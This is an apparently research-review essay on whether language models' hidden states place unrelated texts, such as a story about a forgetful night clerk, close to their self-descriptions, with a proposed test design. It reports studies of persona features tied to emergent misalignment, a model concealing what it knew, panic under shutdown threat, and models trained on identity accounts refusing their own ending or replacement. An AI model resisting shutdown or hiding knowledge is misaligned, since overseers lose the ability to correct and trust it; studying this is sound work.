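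Some of the best evidence about texts by other authors comes from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers interpret each direction, called a *feature*, by looking at the texts that activate it most and by steering the model with it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in GPT-4o that could steer the model towards harmful behaviour. The pre-training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. The same feature is therefore active when the model reads a villain's words and can make the model act like a villain.

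A text can activate such a feature strongly without making the model adopt the character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for texts that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models harmful, but training on instructions and responses a language model had written from the same content did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the response or the model-generated phrasing matters as well as the content.

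Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the model should represent the assistant with many of the same features it uses for people in stories.

A forum copy of *the persona selection model* lists features in Claude models that were active both in the model's own situation and on text about people or characters in similar ones. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active when Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reveal something it knew, and also on stories about characters who conceal their thoughts or feelings. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict was active when the model faced an ethical dilemma and when it read about characters facing one. A panic feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active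 in response to a threat of shutdown and on descriptions of people panicking.

In these cases, texts are close without sharing a subject. A story about a wife who hides her grief and a conversation in which a chatbot withholds a fact could both activate the first feature, although one is about a marriage and the other might be about chemistry. But each example concerns a single feature, so the two texts could still be far apart overall. Marks and colleagues also warn that the features researchers can interpret may be the ones most likely to come from pre-training, which would exaggerate the overlap. The first feature is active for anyone who conceals something, so its activity is not evidence that the model recognises itself in the wife.

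### Characters that the model plays and characters in its stories

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between the assistant and fictional characters. They compared features in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, when it answered normally, when it played one of four characters, and when it wrote a story. The characters were a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog.

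Danilov and colleagues conclude that the characters the model played kept a core of the assistant's features that story characters lack. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model replied as the assistant, the janitor or the dog. In stories, nearly all the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. They report similar results in Llama-3.1-8B.

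This doesn't necessarily contradict Marks and colleagues. A character in a story isn't replying to a user, so there is little reason to expect a feature for offering help to be active. Danilov and colleagues also excluded features that were about equally active in all settings or active in only a small share of samples. The second rule would probably have excluded a feature for concealment, because most of the stories were not about concealment. Their method would therefore miss many of the shared features that Marks and colleagues describe.

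The four characters also suggest that a character can resemble the assistant in one way and differ from it in another. To compare them, the researchers considered features for tone and for recurring subjects, such as teaching or machinery. They divided the share of these features that the assistant and a character had in common by the share expected if the two were independent:

P(assistant and character) / (P(assistant) × P(character))

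A value of 1 means the overlap expected by chance. At the latest layer studied, Jane, the teacher, scored 2.03 and the robot 0.37, so Jane was much closer to the assistant in tone and subject. But the features that make a character behave like the assistant or call itself an AI were strongest in the robot.

The robot's result could still be partly topical, since robots and chatbots are both machines and texts often discuss them together. The night clerk would be a better test because he is human but works in a similar way to the chatbot. If he shared the features that were strong in the robot, a connection between robots and AI couldn't explain the overlap.

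## Is there a direction for a model's talk about itself, and can the model report on it?

Researchers have to choose a chatbot's self-description before they can compare the night clerk's story with it. Chat models give different accounts of what they are, so the result may depend on that choice.

### Self-descriptions differ between models

When asked to describe themselves in a few words, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tend to choose "helpful". Anthropic's models often add "curious" and "honest", OpenAI's often add "concise" and "reliable", and Google's often add "versatile" and "analytical".

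Some models claim to come from another company. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a vendor's page of test results, reports that LongCat's models claimed to be Anthropic's in 412 of 1,000 answers, and DeepSeek's claimed to be OpenAI's in 801 of 3,200. *Some models don't identify with their official name* suggests that companies may accidentally give their models another model's identity by training them on its output. It also warns that services that route questions to many models may add hidden instructions, so such counts are only a rough guide. If the counts are right, a text close to LongCat's self-description may really be close to Claude's.

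Hao and Ho deliberately changed self-descriptions using five accounts of what "I" refers to. Each account defines what counts as the same self and when that self ends. The training dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

The researchers then proposed to end one of the five things while leaving the others alone, and asked the model to approve or decline. In another test, they proposed to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical system or to an unrelated one. The table shows averages over five models. The third column gives the percentage-point change in refusals when the proposal would end the thing the model had learned to identify with.

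| "I" refers to | "I" ends when | Change in refusals | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No copy of them exists | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| One running process | The process stops | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| The model family | It has no members left | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| A goal | No system pursues it | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| A set of preferences | Nothing has them | +24 | 84% | 13% |
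| No added account | – | – | 47% | 58% |

After the training, models became more willing to approve the end of something they did not identify with in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training did not make them resist every change.

These are choices in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each model only once on each account. One of the untrained models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide and gave a decision in only nine of 64 answers about replacing its weights, so its baseline is unreliable. The word "end" may suggest a loss even in a dialogue that expresses no preference, which would make the refusals less surprising.

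The five accounts would match different stories. If a model identifies with its weights, its self-description resembles a story about a play that several theatres can perform on the same night. If it identifies with a goal, a closer match is a story about a campaign that continues as its organisers come and go. The story of the clerk who forgets each shift doesn't fit either very well. A text can therefore be structurally close to one self-description and far from another, even if both come from copies of the same original model. It is unknown whether the training also changed which texts the model represents as close to its self-descriptions.

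### A direction from the word "glint"

Dadfar looked for self-description in models' hidden states. The work began with a prompt that asks a model for 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" The prompt lets the model invent words for what it finds or report nothing. The word "glint" appeared rarely but repeatedly in 145 runs with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so Dadfar chose it as the starting point for a direction in the hidden states.

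Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote ten self-examinations, in which it reported any "glints" (moments of recognition or activation), and ten descriptions of light glinting off a lake. Dadfar recorded the last layer's hidden state wherever "glint" occurred, and found the direction by subtracting the lake descriptions' mean state from the self-examinations' mean state.

The average cosine between the two groups was 0.53, well below the averages within them. Part of the gap is probably due to a difference in meaning, since "glint" refers to an event in the model's processing in the self-examinations and to a flash of light in the lake texts. The study has no third use for comparison, such as the glint in a detective's eye, so we can't tell whether 0.53 is unusually low.

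### Does the direction mark self-reference or topic?

Dadfar next projected 40 new prompts onto the direction. Twenty asked for self-examination (for example, "Examine what happens inside you when processing: 'What are you?'") and twenty did not (for example, "Describe what happens when water freezes").

The group means differed by 4.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*; 95% confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51). If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a random prompt from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 99.9% of the time. So the direction separates more than just two uses of the word "glint".

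But the new prompts have the same weakness as the original texts. A question about the model's processing differs from one about freezing water in subject and vocabulary as well as in self-reference, so a direction for the topic "how computers process things" could also pass this test. The one prompt that fell on the wrong side supports this possibility. It was about the architecture of computer processors and used the word "processing" often, but it was not about the model.

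Another result suggests that the prompt's tone also matters. Dadfar wrote a second version of the long prompt, which tells the model it is "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". This version still asks the model to examine what happens inside it, so the subject and the self-reference are the same. Yet the original, open-ended prompt projected about 2.4 times as far onto the direction. If the direction only marked talk about oneself, the two projections should be about equal, so it may respond more to the language of inner experience.

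Steering gives similar results. Dadfar tried adding the direction at each layer and chose the layer where this most increased the density of introspective words. This was layer 2 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 5 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter one. In 200 further runs with the larger model, steering raised the density from 13.8 to 16.6 words per 1,000 characters under the open-ended prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 under the dismissive one. The 16.6 figure excludes nine runs in which the steered model got stuck repeating itself. The frequency of mechanical words such as "statistical" did not change.

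The pooled effect was 0.59 standard deviations, about half the effect of changing the prompt's wording. Subtracting the direction in the smaller model made its text incoherent but did not remove the introspective language.

There is some evidence against the purely topical explanation. Steering the model while it wrote code, a recipe or an explanation of photosynthesis produced at most two introspective words across the three tasks, whereas a strong direction for the topic of AI might have brought that topic into the recipe. Five random directions did not produce the first-person, experiential language that the real direction produced.

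The direction plausibly mixes subject, tone and self-reference. If so, texts on other subjects could lie far along it. A meditation teacher's instructions to watch each thought arise and fade would share the language of inner experience found in the model's self-descriptions, without mentioning computers. A plainly told story about a forgetful clerk would share much less of that language, even though the clerk works more like a chatbot than a meditating student does. Dadfar tested neither kind of text.

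The direction might also overlap with the Assistant Axis, since questions about a model's inner processes move the model away from its default persona. Dadfar compared the direction only with one for refusing harmful requests. The two were almost perpendicular, as most pairs of directions are.

### Do words such as "loop" describe the model's processing?

Dadfar's main claim is that the words in these self-examinations correspond to what is happening inside the model. Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" in each of 50 unsteered runs with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The study also measured *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between the length of one token's hidden state and the length of the next token's. It is high when the length changes gradually and near zero when the length varies randomly.

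Runs with more loop words had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). As a control, the model wrote 25 texts about subjects such as roller coasters and knitting. These texts contained nine times as many loop words on average, but the correlation was 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the words track the model's state only when the model is examining itself.

The control is too small to support such a firm conclusion. With 25 texts, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.44, so the true value could be the same as in the self-examinations. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. Dadfar calculates that the control could reliably detect only correlations of 0.53 or more.

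The word "pull", which the prompt uses for a numbered step, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure, almost as high as the loop words. But "pull" describes the format of the answer and nothing inside the model. Both correlations could arise if some runs settle into a repetitive list, where the same words recur and the hidden states change little in length. Essays about roller coasters don't have that format, so they can't rule this out. A better control would be 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster.

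Dadfar also had many pairs of word groups and measurements to choose from: 30 for Llama (five groups and six measurements) and 15 for Qwen2.5-32B (three groups and five usable measurements). Dadfar corrects for nine tests, some of them on steered runs, but doesn't state the total number of pairs examined. If all 45 counted, the strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.0011, which the result for "loop" would miss.

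The results for Qwen are statistically stronger but much harder to interpret. Runs with more words such as "mirror" and "reflect" had more power in slow fluctuations of hidden-state length (r = 0.62). In descriptive texts the correlation was −0.09, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But there is no obvious reason why "mirror" should describe a slow fluctuation, so the correlation could be real without the word being an accurate report.

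All of this is the work of one independent researcher. Dadfar built the direction and steered with it only in Llama models, so the Qwen results don't confirm the direction.

### Putting a known concept into the hidden states

Researchers can test a model's reports more directly if they know what its hidden states contain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does this through *concept injection*, in which researchers add a concept to the hidden states themselves. For a word such as "bread", the researchers took the hidden state just before the model's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for many other words. They then added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

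An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no".

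The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. In only two of the 50 injection trials, the answer suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

The study counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state before putting it into words, though the study could test this last criterion only indirectly.

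Ordinary self-descriptions often fail the second requirement. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but it could be repeating what it learned in training, without using any information about its present state. The chatbot's "I keep nothing between conversations" has the same problem.

### How Gemma detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model whose internals the researchers could examine. It scored noticing an injection separately from naming the concept. The table compares the results with those for Claude Opus 4.1, but the first figure for Opus counts an injection as noticed only if the model also named the concept.

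| Model | Noticed the injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (noticed and named) | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 4 | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |

The base model's results show why the false-alarm rate matters. The model reported injections about as often as the chat model did, but it reported them just as often when there were none. In OLMo, another family of models, the ability to detect injections appeared only after developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

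Removing the refusal direction made Gemma report many more real injections, though it also caused some false alarms. Training on a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms. A model may therefore have information about its state that it doesn't normally report, so it could still represent a similarity between a text and its self-descriptions even if it doesn't report one.

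The researchers traced the process to two groups of features. *Gate* features are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called *evidence carriers*, each respond to disturbances in particular directions and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

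This process seems to respond to the disturbance more than to its meaning. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions, for example "bread" minus "justice" and then "justice" minus "bread". The model detected both injections in 23.3% of these pairs. This could not happen if detection depended on how far the hidden state moved in a single direction. For pairs of concepts the model usually missed, it detected both injections in 3.2%.

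Less interesting explanations may account for part of the effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports Godet's finding that steering another model raised the probability of "Yes" about as much for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found that a steered model may partly be reacting to how unusual the text seems under steering. Neither explanation covers all the results. The ability also became unreliable outside ordinary dialogue. Gemma made false reports when asked to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state.

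### What a model can put into words

A hidden state contains much more than a model can describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, tries to identify the part that it can. The method, called the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in a hidden state at one layer affects the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

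Here t is the position of the changed token and t′ is that position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so J captures general tendencies rather than the effects of one context. Combining J with the model's output vectors gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "orange" at some point.

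Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers call the combinations these directions can form the *J-space*. It typically accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the lens also showed "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In this sense, the model has directions for talk about itself, and they can be active while it writes about something else. But the prompt asked for introspection, so this doesn't show that an unrelated text would activate them.

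The study also repeated the injected-thought experiment, but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". Injecting the direction for another word while the model read the question made it name that word in most trials. This result mainly concerns naming, because a model whose answer begins with a claim of detection can't report that it noticed nothing. The experiment therefore can't give a false-alarm rate comparable to the one for Opus 4.1.

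The clearest result is about which part of a concept's vector affects the model's answer. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped that item's vector for another item's. They made the swap either inside or outside the J-space, with changes of equal size. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

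| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

The part of the concept vector inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance but produced nearly all of its effect. When the researchers also prevented the outside part from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the outside part no longer had an effect.

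The cosine between the clerk and chatbot texts could therefore be a poor guide to whether the model can report what they share. If the J-space makes up a tenth of each centred vector's squared length, then by the same arithmetic as for the persona components, two texts that match only there would have a cosine of about 0.1. The model might still be able to report what they share. Two other texts could have a cosine of 0.9 with no match in the J-space, and the model might then be unable to report the similarity.

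These results come mostly from one company's models. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is encouraging but isn't a full replication. The lens covers only single-token concepts, with some extensions to longer phrases, so it would probably miss the clerk's relation to his binder.

### Would "this text resembles me" be evidence?

Suppose the chatbot reads the clerk's story and says it recognises itself in him. It may have reasonably inferred the resemblance from the story and from what it has learned to say about itself. A person who knew how chatbots work could make the same comparison, and so could another company's model. In that case, the answer would be evidence that the story and the chatbot's self-descriptions are analogous, but we would learn nothing from it about the chatbot's hidden states that we couldn't learn from the texts themselves.

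Concept injection avoids this problem because the injected concept appears nowhere in the text, whereas the clerk's forgetting is described in the story. If the concept of bread is injected while a model reads a sentence about a painting, and the model reports thinking of bread, it can't have gotten that from the sentence. In a further experiment, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models performed above chance both at naming an injected concept and at copying out the unrelated sentence they were reading at the time.

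The mechanism in Gemma also seems poorly suited to detecting a likeness between a text and the model itself, because it reacts when a hidden state doesn't fit its context. A story about a forgetful clerk should make the model represent forgetting, so that state fits the context and there is no disturbance to detect. To detect the likeness, the model would have to compare its representation of the clerk with its representation of itself, and the injection experiments didn't require such a comparison.

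In a different experiment that comes closer, researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also added the vector for "bread" to its hidden states from before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. It had apparently compared the word with its own earlier state. But that state belonged to the same conversation, so this kind of comparison would not help with another author's story.

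Asking a model whether a story resembles it could create the likeness the question is meant to reveal. In the July 2026 study, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When the researchers asked it to predict the word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked for the part of speech. In another test, the model copied a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange". So asking "Does this story resemble you?" may bring "AI" or "Claude" into the J-space while the model reads about the clerk.

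Researchers also have no agreed way to count false alarms when a model reports a likeness. A report of an injection can be checked against whether one took place, but almost any two things are alike in some respect. A chat model asked how it resembles a bread recipe could probably answer that someone chose its ingredients in advance. A "yes" about the clerk would be informative only if the model said "no" to recipes and to stories about clerks who remember their guests. Even then, researchers would need to change the model's hidden states while keeping the text the same and see whether the answer changed.

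## How could one test for closeness without a shared topic?

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no study that compares a model's self-descriptions with texts on other subjects. In the nearest work, on the self-index, Li and colleagues kept a text the same and changed the label saying whose message it was. A test for closeness without a shared topic would instead keep the label and the reading conditions the same and vary the text's topic and structure.

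### Four kinds of text

The five example texts form a small experiment. The self-description is the reference point, and the other four texts each represent one combination of topic and structure. The table gives each text's centred cosine with the self-description, which is the cosine after subtracting an average vector. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Structure shared | Structure not shared |
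|---|---|---|
| Topic shared | Another chatbot: 0.70 | Data centres: 0.55 |
| Topic not shared | Night clerk: 0.22 | Bread recipe: 0.05 |

Sharing the topic adds 0.48 when the structure is also shared (0.70 − 0.22) and 0.50 when it isn't (0.55 − 0.05), an average of 0.49. Sharing the structure adds 0.15 when the topic is also shared (0.70 − 0.55) and 0.17 when it isn't (0.22 − 0.05), an average of 0.16. With these scores, the clerk's story is much further from the self-description than the news item is, but closer than an unrelated text.

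The average structure effect can mislead. If the clerk's story had scored 0.05, the same as the recipe, the average would still be 0.075, but all of it would come from texts about AI. The test should therefore compare scores within the bottom row.

The recipe is a poor comparison for the clerk's story because it has no characters, hotel or plot. A better one would be a story about a clerk at the same hotel who knows every returning guest and never opens the binder. If the story about the forgetful clerk scores higher than this one, the hotel can't be the reason. Agarwal (2026) built some test passages in *PoolBench* in a similar way, by rewriting a passage so that only the property under study changed.

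Each cell also needs many stories on different subjects, such as a substitute teacher with a lesson folder or a relief lighthouse keeper with a log. Suppose the cosines within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 40 unrelated stories per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/40), or about 0.02. If the 40 stories are four plots reworded ten times each, and rewordings of the same plot have nearly the same cosine, the standard error is closer to 0.07. Li and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the 15 families of wordings in their test set instead of the 75 individual texts.

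Human raters should check that each text belongs in its cell, for example by choosing which of two stories is more similar in structure to the self-description. The order of the stories has to vary between raters, because Hatzel and colleagues found that annotators in the SemEval task chose the first story about 58% of the time.

One self-description isn't enough either. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* asked five open models 21 introspective questions, ten times each, and no model described itself consistently across the 1,050 answers. Researchers testing for closeness would therefore need to collect many self-descriptions and sort them by structure, because a story about forgetting can only match the ones that mention forgetting.

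### A person who works the same way

Even a clear structure effect might not be specific to the model's self-descriptions, because the clerk's story could be close to any account of someone who forgets and looks things up. The decisive control is therefore a person's self-description with the same structure, such as a relief nurse saying, "I carry nothing over from one shift to the next and work from what is in the charts."

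Suppose the clerk's story scores 0.24 against the nurse's self-description and 0.22 against the model's. The similarity would then be structural and not specific to the model. The studies of self-recognition and persona do not include a comparable control.

The nurse and the clerk both work shifts and look after strangers, so they share some topic as well. To correct for this, the researchers can score the clerk who remembers his guests against the nurse's and the model's self-descriptions. If he scores 0.07 against the nurse and 0.05 against the model, forgetting raises the score by 0.17 in both cases, and the conclusion holds. But if he scores 0.16 against the nurse, forgetting adds only 0.08 there and still 0.17 for the model, a difference that the similar raw scores would have hidden.

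Authorship could also distort the comparison, since hidden states differ clearly between text written by models and text written by people. To control for this, the model should write some of the nurse's self-descriptions, and people should reword some of the model's.

### Other reasons the texts might be close

The table lists seven further controls and the explanation that each would exclude.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
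|---|---|
| Put both texts in the first person, then in the third | They share words such as "I" and "my" |
| Rewrite both in several registers | They share a tone or sentence form |
| Match their lengths | Texts of similar length have similar vectors |
| Take AI words out of the self-description, and add some to stories without the structure | AI vocabulary raises or lowers the score |
| Use another model's self-description | The story is close to chatbots' self-descriptions in general |
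| Run the texts through the base model | The closeness was there before the model became an assistant |
| Paraphrase the self-description | The story matches one particular wording |

Researchers could remove AI vocabulary more safely by editing the words of an existing self-description than by asking the model to describe itself in other words. Without the usual framing, a model may describe a human life, which would change the structure too. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a chat model wrote 25 diary entries as itself, and only one contained AI vocabulary. When the same model wrote as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries did.

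*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) controls for wording in general to test whether the similarities between questionnaire items reflect their meaning or just their surface. It predicts the similarity of each pair from surface features, including shared words, shared character sequences and length, and then removes the predicted part. In separate checks, it deletes words that occur in at least half of the items and paraphrases the original wording. Researchers could apply the same steps to the clerk's story and see how much of the 0.17 remains.

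Correcting for the effect of shared words can also remove part of the effect of structure. This happens if every story with the right structure contains "forgets" and "looks up", because those words help convey the structure. Some of the stories should therefore convey the same structure in different words.

The control with another model works best when both models read all the texts. Suppose the stories are closer to model A's self-description than to model B's when A reads them. If the same is true when B reads them, A's self-description is just more similar to the stories as a text. The effect depends on the reader only if each model's hidden states place the stories nearer to its own self-description. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a finer scale of similarity between models: the model itself, copies trained from different random starting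 points, its base or chat counterpart, other members of its family, and unrelated models. An effect specific to one model should weaken as the other models become less similar to it.

Results from the base model need more careful interpretation. Ackerman and Panickssery found that a chat model could recognise its own writing and its base model couldn't, so differences between the two can be informative. If the text about the clerk is just as close to the self-description in the base model, the closeness doesn't depend on the model having learned to be this assistant, though the chat model might still have learned to use it.

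### Choosing the layer and pooling method

A model with 64 layers and three pooling methods gives 192 versions of the clerk's score, and the highest will usually be an overestimate. The researchers should choose the layer and method using only texts about AI, for example by picking the pair that most reliably scores other chatbots above news items. They can then test that same pair on stories about other subjects.

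Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text in three models, scoring each rule by the probability that a classifier would rank a passage with the property above one without it. The best rule had a mean score of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for using only the last token, but the gap was larger for properties of medium difficulty, at 0.04 to 0.11. Averaging over all tokens was among the most consistent rules across the three models.

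No pooling rule is best for everything. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, max pooling did best on some content, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the last token was better for detecting truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

Another of Agarwal's results is more worrying for this test. Some pairs of passages differed only in the words marking a relation such as causation or contrast. Classifiers stayed near chance on these pairs under every pooling rule, as did a reference method that used gradients to find the relevant tokens. The clerk's story depends on a causal relation, because his forgetting is the reason he uses the binder. If his score is no higher than that of the clerk who remembers, the pooled vectors may have lost this relation. Matching individual tokens between the texts,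 as Lee and colleagues did for analogies, would be a useful second measure.

The model should also read both texts under the same conditions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) pools hidden states over 128 tokens that a model generates after a prompt. That method suits a study of generated text, but here it would compare a self-description the model is writing with a story it is reading. The researchers should instead paste each text into a new conversation, preceded by the same instructions and label.

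### Removing the topic and keeping the structure

Topic has a much larger effect than structure in the worked example, so one option is to remove it before measuring closeness. A rough way is to subtract a topical similarity score, as the SemEval organisers did when choosing stories. A more precise way is to remove the directions in the hidden states that distinguish topics.

Removing topic can remove structure as well. Suppose each hidden state is approximately

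h = zT + yS + other content

where z is 1 for texts about AI and 0 for others, y is 1 for texts with the forgetting structure and 0 for others, and T and S are the vectors that topic and structure contribute. If the other content is the same on average in both groups, the difference in means between texts about AI and other texts is

T + (p₁ − p₀)S

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two groups that have the structure. If 80% of the texts about AI have it and 20% of the others do, the supposed topic direction is T + 0.6S. With equal numbers of texts in all four cells, p₁ equals p₀ and the direction is T alone. This is a good reason to fit the direction on the balanced set and not on whatever texts about AI are available.

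Balance doesn't fully solve the problem, because projecting out T also shortens S unless the two are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.5, the projection reduces S to 87% of its length.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE, which removes all linear correlation with a label while changing the vectors as little as possible. The label was a document's language or source. In one multilingual search test, the share of searches that ranked the right document first rose from 18% to 83%. But they warn that LEACE can also alter the remaining content, especially content related to what was removed.

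*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that removes the linear correlation with one label and exactly preserves the covariance with another. In the balanced set, its projection P would remove the topic vector T (PT = 0) and leave the structure vector S unchanged (PS = S). This is impossible if T and S point in the same direction. The method also needs labels showing which texts have the structure, so the final test has to use new stories on new subjects.

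Removing a property such as topic or language from embeddings can leave traces of it, even when the labels are good. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, removed information about language from embeddings of Swiss court decision summaries. Afterwards, a linear classifier scored 0.58 at identifying the language, where 0.5 is chance, but a small neural network scored 0.92. Such traces weaken any claim that the topic is gone more than they affect the average dot product between texts, which depends on the group averages.

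Removing too many directions also makes translations harder to find. In the same collection, a given translation was among the ten nearest texts 49% of the time with the original embeddings. This rose to 97% when Kiepura and colleagues removed the two directions along which the embeddings varied most, but fell to 88% when they removed 22 or 23. That collection had only three languages, whereas separating 40 subjects can take up to 39 directions. Kiepura and colleagues studied only language and source, and did not test cases where the unwanted property is correlated with the content of interest, as topic and structure often are.

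The researchers should report the clerk's score both with and without topic removal, because a structure effect that appears only after removal would be much less convincing than one that appears in both scores.

### Closeness, use and recognition

The first stage of the test measures only *closeness*, which researchers can compute without asking the model anything. A second stage would look for use and recognition. *Use* means that the model's output depends on whatever makes the two texts close. *Recognition* means that the model represents the story as resembling itself in particular, and that its report of a resemblance depends on that representation.

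A test could start with a self-related direction in the model's activations. The self-recognition vector is a poor choice because it concerns who wrote a text. One could instead show the model the same descriptions with two different introductions, "This describes you" and "This describes another company's assistant", and take the difference between the mean activations. This keeps the topic, structure and wording of the descriptions identical. If stories about forgetful clerks extend further along this direction than stories about clerks who remember, they share something with descriptions introduced as being about the model.

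The best direction for measuring this may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how texts vary within each group, and λ controls how much that variation matters. For example, let Δμ be (1, 1) and let the variance be 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With λ = 0, w is proportional to (0.25, 1), because the first axis is noisier. As λ grows, w approaches the direction of (1, 1). For truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best with a smaller λ, while steering worked best closer to the plain difference in means. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

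They also compared directions whose side effects were the same size, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Otherwise, one direction can seem better than another just because it disturbs the model more. The clerk test would need the same control, along with random directions whose side effects are the same size.

The researchers could test whether steering changes the model's judgment of likeness by giving it two stories and asking which character works more like the model does, the forgetful clerk or the one who remembers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used similar forced choices between words to compare eight chat models' judgments with their hidden states. A forced choice also avoids the problem that a model can find some likeness between itself and almost anything. As a control, the researchers could ask which clerk works more like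 the nurse. If steering changes both answers equally, the steering direction affects comparisons in general.

Steering might make the model see itself in any story, so steering alone can't show that the model uses this story's closeness to the self-description. A more specific experiment would adapt the swap that Li and colleagues used for message labels. While the model reads about the forgetful clerk, the researchers would replace the component that makes his story close to the self-description with the same component from the story about the other clerk. If the model then stops choosing him, it was using that component. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the label mark mainly took effect at the tokens that close a message and before the last third of the layers, so an edit confined to the late layers could miss a real effect.

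A correct choice isn't enough to show recognition, because the model may only be repeating what it learned in training, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out. Example answers in the prompt can also influence its reports. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad edited the hidden states of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. When the prompt contained examples from the wrong source, the reports moved towards those examples. In the clerk test, the researchers should therefore keep the edit fixed and change the examples. A report that follows the examples instead of the edit isn't evidence of recognition.

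### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The two clerks score the same | No sign of structural closeness, or the pooled vectors lost it |
| The forgetful clerk scores higher, but not after the controls for wording and style | Stylistic closeness |
| He scores higher after those controls, and forgetting adds as much for the nurse as for the model | Structural closeness, with nothing specific to the model |
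| Forgetting adds more for chatbots than for the nurse, whichever chatbot it is | Closeness to descriptions of AI in general |
| Forgetting adds more for the model's own self-description, but only in its own hidden states | Closeness specific to this model |
| Exchanging the shared component also changes which clerk the model says is like it | The model uses the closeness |
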